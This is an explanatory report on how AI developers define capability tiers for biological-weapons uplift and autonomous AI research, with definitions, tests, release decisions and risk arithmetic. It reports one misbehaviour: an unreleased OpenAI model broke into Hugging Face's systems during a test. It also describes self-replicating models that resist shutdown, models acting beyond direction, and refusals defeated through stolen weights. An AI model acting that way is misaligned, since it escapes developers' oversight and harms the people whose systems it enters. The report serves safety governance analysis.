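# Capability tiers for frontier AI in biology and autonomous work: definitions, tests, release decisions and forecasts

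## What a capability tier is and how it is meant to work

AI developers sort their most capable models into tiers according to the dangerous things a model could do or help a person do. Each tier begins at a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer judges that a model could contribute to severe harm unless someone adds safeguards. When a model crosses that threshold, it enters the tier, and the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. These include filtering requests, vetting users, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model).

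Developers assign tiers separately for each domain, so one model can hold different ratings. OpenAI uses two tiers: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. In November 2026 it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but rated only Astra High for AI self-improvement.

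### The if-then commitment

Capability tiers are meant to let a developer set its safety rules before it builds a dangerous model. The most serious dangers may come from models that don't exist yet, and a developer that waits for such a model before writing its rules will write them when it already has a valuable product ready to sell. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, said when announcing the third version of its safety policy that it had built the original around conditional, or if-then, commitments. In these, the developer promises in advance that specific safeguards will be in place if a model reaches a specific threshold.

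In a simple example from biology, the developer starts by naming a harm, such as a person with modest training making and releasing a known biological agent that kills many people. It then asks what such a person lacks today and what a model would have to provide. The answer becomes the threshold, which Anthropic and OpenAI both place at roughly the point where a model gives significant help to people with a basic technical background. This help is measured as uplift, which is how much better people perform the task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. A model that only repeats information available in a library provides little uplift.

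Next the developer tests the model, starting with quick sets of questions and sometimes going on to slow studies with human participants. A poor score is informative only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. After testing, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, and the company's leadership makes the final one. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

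If they conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, the "then" half of the promise applies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to having sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back.

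Anthropic went through these steps for biology in May 2025, when it turned on stricter protections. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen what users send and what the model returns. Anthropic acted as a precaution and had not established that its model had crossed the capability threshold.

OpenAI more recently applied the procedure to cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, it disclosed preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might meet the Critical threshold. It paused work on Astra and made new monitoring, which uses about 20% extra computing, mandatory for its most capable training runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first Critical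 one, and described the stronger safeguards it would require for release.

Events in the same weeks exposed a weakness in the scheme, which is that an if-then commitment protects people only if the developer notices in time that the condition has been met. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not running the new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

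Anthropic also hoped that the policy would force its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launch, that it would prompt competitors to adopt similar rules, and that companies and governments would have a shared signal to act each time a model crossed a threshold. In 2026 it reported that the first two had largely happened and the third mostly had not. It had found pre-set levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and a developer unsure whether its own model has crossed a threshold has a weak case for asking others to respond.

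### Four things a capability threshold is not

A risk threshold limits the probability of harm of a given size. A regulator might, for example, tolerate no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. To apply such a limit to an AI model, an assessor would need to estimate how many people want to commit an attack, how many of them would get past the model's safeguards, and how many the police would stop. A capability threshold depends only on what the model can do, which testers can at least try to measure. A model behind strong filters and a stolen copy circulating freely have the same capabilities but pose very different risks.

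Official documents vary in how clearly they separate capability from risk. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories define tiers by capability and may add estimates of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets legal duties in California and the EU, has separate headings for defining tiers and for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Other developers mix the two. Meta uses the term "risk thresholds" but defines some of them by uplift, while Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons combines uplift with the additional harm expected to result.

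A **compute threshold** is a set amount of compute, the calculation that goes into training a model. A developer knows how much compute it has used without testing for dangerous abilities, which makes compute a convenient trigger for rules. But compute is only a rough guide to ability, because training methods improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which together make a ninefold "effective" increase. OpenAI said in 2025 that it can sometimes improve its models without a major new training run.

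Developers can still use compute to decide when to test a model. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training. The increase in the example above would easily have passed the fourfold mark in effective compute, but not in raw compute. Passing the mark only required Anthropic to test again, and the results determined whether the model had reached a new tier.

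Anthropic's early vocabulary encouraged people to confuse capability tiers with safeguard levels. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) at first referred both to classes of models and to the protections those models needed. In October 2024 Anthropic restricted the term to the protections, so that ASL-2 meant one set of measures and ASL-3 a stricter one. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to define each new level in advance, saying that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete groups.

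Tiers and safeguards need not rise together. Anthropic has two chemical and biological tiers. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns replacing the rare expertise needed for novel weapons. For CB-2 the company plans protections at least as strong as those for CB-1, applied to a wider range of uses, so a model could move up a tier and remain under ASL-3 measures. A developer can also tighten its safeguards before it knows whether a model has reached the tier, as happened in May 2025. Anthropic now uses the ASL labels only for protections already in operation. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid, so for future models it asks what argument a developer would have to make about the remaining danger.

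A model's willingness to do harm does not affect its capability tier. A model that knows enough to guide a novice through making a weapon has reached the tier for that capability, even if it refuses every request. Developers train models to refuse, but the model keeps the knowledge, which can become available if users find a way around the refusals or a thief obtains the weights and alters the model.

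A test from late 2026 shows how loosely a model's refusals can be connected to its capability. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, examined several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra built on the same underlying model with different safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early variant without the external filters that rarely refused requests in one hazardous category. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused them throughout. An assessor who inferred capability from refusals would have concluded that the model had lost a dangerous ability between the early variant and the updated one.

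Refusals can mislead testers too, since a model that declines to answer scores as badly as one that does not know the answer. SecureBio therefore also worked with an unreleased variant from which OpenAI had left out the biological safeguards. A developer may cite reliable refusal as a safeguard when arguing that a model in a high tier is safe to release, but not as evidence that the model belongs in a lower tier.

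### Origins and current versions

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter containment for more hazardous organisms. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels loosely on that system, and both match precautions to the level of danger. The analogy is imperfect because a laboratory usually knows what a pathogen can do before the sample arrives, while an AI developer has to find out what a model can do after making it.

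METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a Preparedness Framework that graded models on four levels, from Low to Critical; the company cut these to two in 2025. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in some domains to identify less extreme risks sooner.

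| Developer | Policy | First version | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 19, 2023 | 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 18, 2023 | 2, April 15, 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, April 17, 2026 |

Anthropic still listed 3.4 as its newest version when it updated its policy page on December 2, 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, but it seems to have published no replacement. OpenAI was still assessing models against High and Critical in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the report of test results published with the November launch.

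The practice has spread beyond these three companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025. The twelve were the three above and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

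METR looked for nine elements in each policy, and its counts suggest that safeguards are more common than the capability thresholds meant to trigger them. All twelve developers described deployment safeguards, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy, and eleven addressed the security of model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds. Nine gave a schedule for testing, nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to full elicitation, although a threshold is of little use if the tests underestimate the model's capabilities. These counts cover what the companies wrote, and METR did not use them to grade compliance.

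Legislators have since adopted the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities.

### Why biology and autonomy

Three dangers recur most often in the policies that METR surveyed: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger partly explain the list. The company looks for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biological weapons fit these criteria well. Nobody can undo an epidemic once it has spread, and a language model might supply the human expertise whose scarcity Anthropic regards as the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

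Autonomy is a more loosely defined category, covering models that act for long periods without supervision, models that could copy themselves and sustain their own operation, and models that do the work of AI researchers. Developers now focus mainly on the last. Anthropic's two reasons are that AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than research in other fields, and that automating it could speed up AI progress so much that every other threat develops very quickly. If the second reason is right, crossing a threshold for AI research is also a warning about biology, because the company may then have much less time to prepare for the next biological tier.

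The two domains call for different kinds of protection. In biology, the harm depends on a person who wants to cause it, so the developer can put filters and identity checks between that person and the model. A thief or a hostile state could misuse an automated researcher, but the model might also cause harm through its own actions. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) distinguishes misuse of a model that accelerates AI research from the danger that the model takes actions nobody directed. Google DeepMind accordingly extended its safety reviews to large-scale use of such models inside the company, where filters on public requests offer no protection against a model working on its successor.

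Willingness does not affect a model's biological tier, but it matters once a developer's systems have wide access to sensitive assets. Anthropic says the developer should then offer arguments that include evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly distinguished misuse from loss of control. Amodei wrote that misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

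The if-then scheme fits the pace of progress least well. An AI system that speeds up research may never do anything that a filter should block or a monitor should flag, but the speedup is dangerous because it leaves everyone else little time to adapt. Anthropic acknowledged this gap in an October 2026 roadmap, which suggested that policies against deploying dangerous models may need a companion policy on the speed of development. The company plans to publish a framework for this by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

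## How biological tiers are defined

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define their biological tiers in a sentence or two. The definitions sound alike but differ in whose abilities count, what kind of weapon counts, and what the model's help is compared with. A model could therefore reach a tier at one company but not the nearest equivalent at another.

The wording in the table comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model released with two sets of safeguards.

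| Tier | Definition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | The model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | The model is capable of "functionally replacing rare expert talent, which is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons" |
| OpenAI, High | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" |
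| OpenAI, Critical | The model "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat ...", or, connected to equipment, can produce a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention" |
| Google DeepMind, CCL | The model "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

Anthropic has also used a longer version of CB-1. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of its earlier Claude Mythos Preview model, the model must be able to help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that could help someone make a weapon but not use it would meet the shorter version but might not meet this one. OpenAI's definition of High covers creation but not deployment.

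The companies' tiers also differ in which weapons they cover. Google DeepMind's threshold includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's two tiers leave out and OpenAI only studies as a possible future category. OpenAI's tiers cover both chemical and biological weapons, but the company considers biological weapons potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. A model strong in chemistry but weak in biology could therefore meet the written definition of High without those tests revealing it.

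### Who receives the help

OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. Anthropic's longer definition gives the example of an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A model could therefore reach both CB-1 and High without being useful to someone who had never studied science.

Google DeepMind sorts people by their resources instead of their skill. Skilled people often have more resources, but a lone specialist may have years of laboratory training and very little money. A model that helped only such specialists to make a known weapon could reach the CCL, because they count as low-resourced actors, but not CB-1 or High, which concern people with basic training. If a model's help were useful only to those who could afford a well-equipped laboratory, such as a rich organization that employs no scientists, it could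 count toward CB-1 and High but not toward the CCL.

Anthropic has used both ways of sorting. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* describes people who might misuse a model to obtain known weapons as individuals or small groups with limited resources. Those who might pursue novel weapons are "moderately resourced" and could include teams backed by experts. The thresholds in the table drop resources and refer to technical background and rare talent instead.

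Many assessments assume that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. If lacking this skill is the main barrier for novices, a model that only supplies text will not help them much. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this assumption has given developers a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive, and to past efforts to document difficult biological procedures step by step.

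The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can do demanding practical work outside a professional laboratory. It is weaker evidence of how many others tried and failed, and skill in chemistry may not carry over to work with living material. Still, if Brent and McKelvey are even partly right, some models may have reached the novice tiers before their developers thought they had.

### Known and novel weapons

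Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve their lower tier for known weapons, meaning those that somebody has already developed, and their upper tier mainly for novel ones, because they expect the scale of harm to differ. OpenAI expects a model at High, its lower tier, to make terrorist attacks by non-state groups more likely and more frequent. Its example for Critical, the upper tier, is a new threat comparable to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class of agents, which spread easily and have high mortality. OpenAI says that millions of people could die if the ability to create such threats spreads. In February, Anthropic described possible damage far beyond that of COVID-19, but called its account of the threat "inherently uncertain".

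Skill level and weapon type combine to give four cases. CB-1 and High cover novices working on known weapons, while CB-2 and Critical cover experts working on novel weapons. A model that could enable a novice to develop a novel weapon would presumably belong in the upper tiers too. Anthropic considered that possibility in February, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could neither help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons nor give novices enough help to develop them. Neither company has a tier for experts working on known weapons.

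Anthropic presumes that a well-resourced group could already make a known weapon, so a model would change little. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputes this in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that making a task much easier matters even for a group that could have managed it anyway. He also thinks the definition assumes its conclusion, since "well-resourced" comes to mean little more than "already able to do it".

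OpenAI makes an exception to its usual pattern for a model that can carry out the full process of producing a regulated threat without human help. It rates such a model Critical even if the model can produce only known threats. Under Anthropic's wording, the same model would reach CB-1 and might go no higher.

The upper tiers also differ on the expert's role. OpenAI requires only that the model enable an expert to develop something novel. Since a change of wording in 2026, Anthropic has required that the model stand in for the expert. If a leading scientist used a model to develop a novel threat that they could not have developed alone, OpenAI could call the model Critical, but Anthropic could object that the project still needed the scientist. Mowshowitz accepts the replacement of scarce expertise as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path.

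Google DeepMind has one CCL for this domain and does not distinguish between known and novel weapons. A model would reach it by making a novel weapon possible for a small, poorly funded group or by giving such a group enough help with a known one. Because the CCL covers only actors with limited resources, a model whose help was useful only to a well-funded state laboratory could be Critical at OpenAI and CB-2 at Anthropic without reaching it.

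### Compared with what, and how much

Uplift is the difference between what people can do with a model and what they could do without it, so its size depends on the baseline. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Neither Anthropic definition in the table specifies a baseline.

A baseline without recent AI prevents developers from raising the danger in small steps that never trigger a tier. Suppose each of five successive models adds two percentage points to a novice's chance of success. The fifth model then adds only two points compared with the fourth, but ten compared with a world that has none of the five. A developer that used the previous model as its baseline might never find that any model had crossed the threshold.

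The baselines chosen by OpenAI and Google DeepMind can still lead to different classifications of the same model. If ordinary scientific publications after 2021 made a hazardous task easier, a model that merely relayed them would offer new help compared with 2021, but little compared with the present day minus generative AI, since people could read the same publications themselves. On a literal reading, that model might be High at OpenAI but fall short of Google DeepMind's CCL. Testing against OpenAI's 2021 baseline also involves some guesswork, because nobody can easily give a control group the internet as it was then.

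Google DeepMind and Anthropic both consider present-day alternatives later, when they judge risk. Google DeepMind may treat the danger added by a release as low if other public models are equally capable and have weaker protections. The model stays in its tier, but the company may accept weaker safeguards. In its February report, Anthropic estimated how much risk its models add to that already posed by other developers' systems. It also estimated how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own.

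The definitions rely on words such as "meaningful" to say how much help is enough. A number would settle this only if the developer also said what it measured. For example, if 10,000 people who want to complete a dangerous project use a model that raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, it adds 20 successes on average. A model that raises the chance from 5% to 15% also triples it, but adds 1,000 successes.

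Saving time also differs from making something possible. Anthropic cites a study of 2025 models that measured an uplift of 1.42 times. That figure does not worry Mowshowitz much, because AI will speed up almost all mental work. Mowshowitz would find a speedup of ten times or more alarming, but worries most about people becoming able to do what they could not reasonably have done at all. OpenAI's phrase "enables them to create" fits that last concern. Anthropic's "meaningfully help" is broader, since it could include help that only saves time.

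### Hard cases

Some models may save experts a great deal of time but still not enable a novice to complete a project, possibly because novices get stuck following wrong answers that experts would recognize and discard. Taken literally, CB-1 and High do not cover such a model, because both concern people with basic training. Google DeepMind's CCL might cover it if the experts had limited resources and the time saved increased expected harm.

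OpenAI's Critical tier would cover a model that saves experts time if the saving made a novel weapon possible. Large savings can do this, because speeding up work that much differs little in practice from enabling it. An expert will not finish a project that takes forty years, but may finish it if a model cuts the time to four.

Anthropic seems to treat help to experts as evidence about novices. *CB Threat Models* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, partly because it gave specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. This evidence is indirect because novices may be unable to use the model's answers, even if it can probably provide information they lack. It is a fair reason for caution, but it means Anthropic may place a model in CB-1 before anyone has shown that a novice can succeed with it.

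A model that knows the facts but has poor strategic judgment is also hard to classify. It can answer a precise question correctly, but it cannot tell which of several approaches is feasible or when to abandon a failing one. It may still meet CB-1, because many of the important choices for a known weapon have already been made and reliable facts may be enough. For a novel weapon, those choices are much of what a rare expert contributes, so a model that makes them badly cannot fully replace the expert. The same model could be Critical under OpenAI's definition if an expert supplied the judgment and lacked only the facts.

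Anthropic's August 2026 assessment cites poor strategic judgment as a reason to doubt that anyone would gain much from a single interaction with a model, and treats sustained use as the greater danger. Mowshowitz agrees about sustained use but considers the rest of the argument confused, because a single exchange could make a large difference to a group that has a tactical problem or lacks one particular piece of knowledge.

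Simple arithmetic supports the objection. If a project has five steps that must all succeed, a team with a 50% chance at each step completes it about 3% of the time. A model that makes one step certain only doubles that to about 6%. A second team, with a 90% chance at four of the steps and a 1% chance at the fifth, has an overall chance below 1%. A model that makes the fifth step certain raises that to about 66%, even though it contributes no more than the model did for the first team.

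The amount of uplift therefore depends on what the model's users lack. An assessor who tests a model with one group may badly misjudge its value to another, and a short definition cannot describe every group. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

### From the novel-weapons tier to a level of risk

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic updated the threshold for novel weapons and estimated the chances that someone tries to develop one, succeeds and then uses it. Mowshowitz sets out the figures.

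Anthropic estimates the risk from a well-resourced attempt to develop a weapon more dangerous than any before it, in violation of international agreements. It puts the chance that any one actor makes such an attempt at 1% to 10%, and gives the same range for the chance that an attempt succeeds in creating something much worse than COVID-19. If a weapon exists, Anthropic estimates a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody releases it, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the three low figures together, and then the three high ones, gives the range of risk from a single actor.

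| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An actor makes a serious attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Release within a decade, given success | 5% | 20% |
| Product for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Product for ten actors | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, ten times the single-actor result at both ends. About ten actors would account for the difference, as would fewer actors who each made several attempts, but the number ten is inferred from the arithmetic. Mowshowitz, reviewing the same figures, asks how many actors are assumed and how many attempts each can make.

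The top of the range is 400 times the bottom. Uncertainty about attempts contributes a factor of ten, uncertainty about success another factor of ten, and uncertainty about release a factor of four. The geometric mean of the two ends is about 1 in 1,000 per decade.

For comparison, Anthropic says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, or more. It thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19, though it considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. The high estimate, 1 in 50 per decade, is about 0.2% per year. At ten times the damage, the expected loss would be twice that in Anthropic's comparison. At the low estimate, it would be one two-hundredth of that.

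Mowshowitz distrusts arguments that multiply several unlikely steps to reach a small number, and notes that this one has only three steps. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as saying that the first step is probably already happening, and points out that accidental releases have happened before. To Mowshowitz, a 1% to 10% chance of an attempt seems too low for large states, given the historical record. The estimate for release seems far too low, especially for accidents.

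Another objection is that the steps depend on each other. Mowshowitz asks whether the chance of success depends on how much AI helps, and expects many more attempts if would-be attackers believe they can succeed. A model that raised only the chance of success, from 1% to 10%, would multiply the risk by ten. If the better odds also raised the chance of an attempt from 1% to 10%, the risk would rise a hundredfold. Anthropic's range is wide enough to include both changes, but someone who updated only the chance of success after a new model appeared would miss most of the increase.

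The number of actors may also change. Mowshowitz accepts that catastrophe remains unlikely as long as few groups can make an attempt and they do not include the major terrorist organizations and states. If models enable many more groups to make an attempt, the estimated chance of a release grows almost in proportion. With a hundred actors instead of ten, and Anthropic's other high figures unchanged, it would be nearly 1 in 5 per decade.

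Mowshowitz also rejects the top of the range as an upper limit. He would not put the risk as low as 0.2% per year even without AI, and he thinks such a low result from such an uncertain model should make its makers suspicious. These objections are judgments, as Anthropic's inputs are, and they don't produce a better number. But they are good reason to treat 1 in 50 as a plausible estimate rather than a ceiling. Mowshowitz adds that containing the danger would be extremely important even at 2% per decade.

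*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses historical cases and expert judgment to estimate how a given AI capability would change the yearly risk from less skilled attackers. Its hypothetical AI systems help people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering plan an attack, and raise by 10 percentage points the share of them who could make a pathogen of a given complexity. The estimated chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0% per year.

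That increase corresponds to 12,000 additional expected deaths per year, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic of this kind. The capability resembles CB-1 more than CB-2, yet the resulting yearly probability is five times Anthropic's high estimate for novel weapons. This suggests that a higher tier doesn't necessarily mean a more probable catastrophe, since there are far more science graduates than well-resourced weapons programs. It doesn't show that the lower tier is more dangerous, because the two estimates use different methods and describe events of different sizes.

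### Specialized biological tools

Some AI systems that could contribute to a biological weapon are specialized tools, rather than chatbots, that make predictions or designs for particular kinds of biological work. Researchers use these tools to develop drugs, among other things. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, from the US research organization RAND, warns that people could also misuse them to create more dangerous pathogens. RAND had earlier worked with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on a global index of the tools' risks.

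The companies' definitions fit specialized biological tools badly. A chatbot can explain each step to a beginner, but a specialized tool generally returns a technical result that only a trained person can interpret. It may therefore extend what an expert can do while giving a novice almost no help. A test of whether it could guide someone with a basic technical background would miss most of the danger.

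RAND proposed a separate system in December 2026. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon, Hoard and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for the hazardous capabilities of the tools themselves and links each capability to a policy response. Although the title refers to risk thresholds, the triggers are based on capability. The responses include steps policymakers can take before a tool reaches the threshold.

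This applies the if-then commitment to a whole field. Berke and colleagues address public and private decision-makers because no existing mechanism ties protections for these tools to particular technical advances. They add that current rules are not equipped to respond to a new hazardous capability in near real time.

The approach had support among specialists. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes workshops whose participants wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators of risk. They strongly favored modular if-then frameworks. A modular design is attractive because a government could revise the threshold for one capability without reopening the others.

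Separate thresholds are hardest to apply when a general model operates a specialized tool. A novice may lack the skill to use the tool, and the general model may be unable to do the tool's work, but together they could give the novice a capability that neither provides alone. OpenAI's definition of Critical partly covers this case, because it includes a model connected to tools and equipment, but only if the system can complete the whole process without human intervention. General models are also taking over some of the specialized work. Anthropic's evaluations for CB-2 already include biological modeling and design tasks, so the same advance could bring a chatbot closer to a company's tier and a specialized tool closer to one of RAND's thresholds.

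## How autonomy and AI research tiers are defined

Autonomy tiers measure what a model can do with little human help, whereas biological tiers mostly measure how much a model helps people. Developers have changed their minds about which autonomous abilities matter. Since 2023, their policies have used "autonomy" to mean four things: a model's ability to survive and copy itself, finish long tasks unaided, replace research staff, and speed up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now set their thresholds mainly by the last two.

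### Four senses of autonomy

The first sense is often called autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI defines it as the ability to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown", acquire the resources to maintain and expand its own operations, and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy described an advanced form in which models earn their own revenue and use it to run copies of themselves.

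Anthropic's test for long tasks was whether a model could do a wide range of software engineering jobs that take an expert two to eight hours. OpenAI's equivalent, Long-range Autonomy, is the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to complete a harmful task, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

To replace research staff, models must do their whole job, including the parts that are hard for models. Speeding up AI progress is an effect on a company or the field, and it can come from people and models working together.

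A model can be autonomous in one sense but not another. It might finish week-long tasks but choose research questions so badly that its developer still needs human researchers. Thousands of AI assistants that each need a human supervisor could speed up research without replacing anyone. A company could also replace its whole research staff with AI and gain little speed if a shortage of chips was limiting its research.

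| Sense | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving and copying itself | Threshold in 2023, downgraded in October 2024, no threshold now | Research category since April 2025 | No separate level |
| Doing long tasks unaided | Checkpoint in the 2025 policy, no threshold now | Research category since April 2025 | No separate level |
| Replacing or adding research staff | Formerly AI R&D-4, now one of two tests for a single threshold | High, and one of two indicators for Critical | Automation level 1 |
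| Speeding up AI progress | Formerly AI R&D-5, now the other test for that threshold | The other indicator for Critical | Acceleration level 1 |

### Why self-replication gave way to AI research

Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024 the company downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt further testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explains in its change log that it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that self-replication, at the levels it first considered, did not require ASL-3 protections.

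In the same revision, Anthropic introduced its first AI research threshold, for systems that could significantly advance AI development. The company feared that rapid and unpredictable advances might outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. It also thought that automated AI research could give early warning of automated research in other fields.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it split its Model Autonomy category into three. It kept only self-improvement as a tracked category, which has thresholds and required safeguards. Its reason was that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to remedy. Self-replication and long-range autonomy became research categories, which the company studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI said their threat models were not yet mature enough, but that both could become tracked categories later.

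OpenAI's definition of self-replication excludes any harm that relies on abilities the company tracks in other categories. A model that broke into computers to copy itself would be using cyber capabilities, so OpenAI could deal with it under cybersecurity. The definition therefore covers only a model that sustains itself by other means and still does severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A plausible route to such harm is harder to describe without the excluded abilities.

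AI research is also easier for a developer to observe, because it happens inside the company every day. In most domains, Google has to allow for outsiders who put more effort than its own testers into drawing out a model's abilities. But it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence alongside formal tests.

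A drawback of the change is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now has safeguards that take effect when a model becomes able to sustain itself outside their control. Other rules partly fill this gap. Google DeepMind notes that security measures for model weights also guard against a model trying to copy itself out of the company. At OpenAI, a High or Critical rating in any tracked category triggers a report on safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

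### The definitions

The table gives the exact wording where it is short and a close paraphrase elsewhere.

| Tier | Definition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (March 2025 to February 2026) | The model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (March 2025 to February 2026) | The model can "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", so that one year brings two average years' growth in effective compute |
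| Anthropic, automated R&D (current) | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress", plausibly due in large part to automation |
| OpenAI, High | The model's impact equals giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 |
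| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automated, as shown by "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a new model generation in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | People have used the model to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | The model "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost |

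AI R&D-4 and OpenAI's High both concern the work of one staff member, but only AI R&D-4 required full automation. A model that did nine-tenths of a junior researcher's job at almost no cost would not have met it. The same model might reach High, which depends on the model's overall effect on the company's researchers, who may supervise it. GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating for self-improvement therefore does not mean that it can replace anyone at OpenAI.

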